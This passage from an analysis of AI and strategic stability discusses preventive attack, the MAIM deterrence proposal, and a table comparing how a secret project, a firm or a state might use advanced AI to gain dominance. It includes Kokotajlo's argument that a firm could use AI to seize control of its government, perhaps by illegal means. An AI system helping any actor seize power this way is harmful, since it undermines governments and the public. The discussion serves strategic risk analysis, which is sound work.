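Leaders can only guess at q. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might lead a state to start a war over AI. Clark (2025), discussing their research in *Import AI 430*, says the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma in warning governments about powerful AI, which could help them prepare but could also make them readier to attack. In the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND makes the related point that a country might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

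Some strategists want to use this threat to keep the peace. Under a proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), great powers would deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage or attack AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, along with ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could survive a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack and more time to find out whether the lead was real.

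### Secret projects, firms and states

| Defector | Economic route | Military route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret project | Mostly closed, because it can't sell its best AI or build factories openly | Surprise cyberattack | Few chips and the risk of exposure |
| Firm | Capital would have to double within weeks | Control of a government's forces | Its home government |
| State | More than half of world output and tight control of copying | Cyber operations and new weapons | Nuclear weapons and opposing alliances |

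Rivals can't respond to a project they haven't noticed, so a secret project has the most time to act. But it also has the fewest chips, and almost anything it did to gain wealth or power would reveal it.

A firm can coordinate its actions better than a country and refuse sales that would help competitors. But its government can seize its chips or force it to share its technology, and has strong security reasons to do so. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes in his review, thinks that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a corporation could. Kokotajlo replies that a firm could use AI to help it gain control of its government through lobbying, political campaigns and perhaps illegal means, without having to fight it. He thinks that a firm doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several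 years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

A state already has an army, a tax base and the power to restrict exports. The United States comes closest to meeting the conditions for dominance, since it has most of the world's AI chips and, with its allies, more than half of world output. But it would need those allies to cooperate. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments, home to the chip-equipment maker ASML and the chipmaker TSMC, might hesitate to help the United States become powerful enough not to need them.
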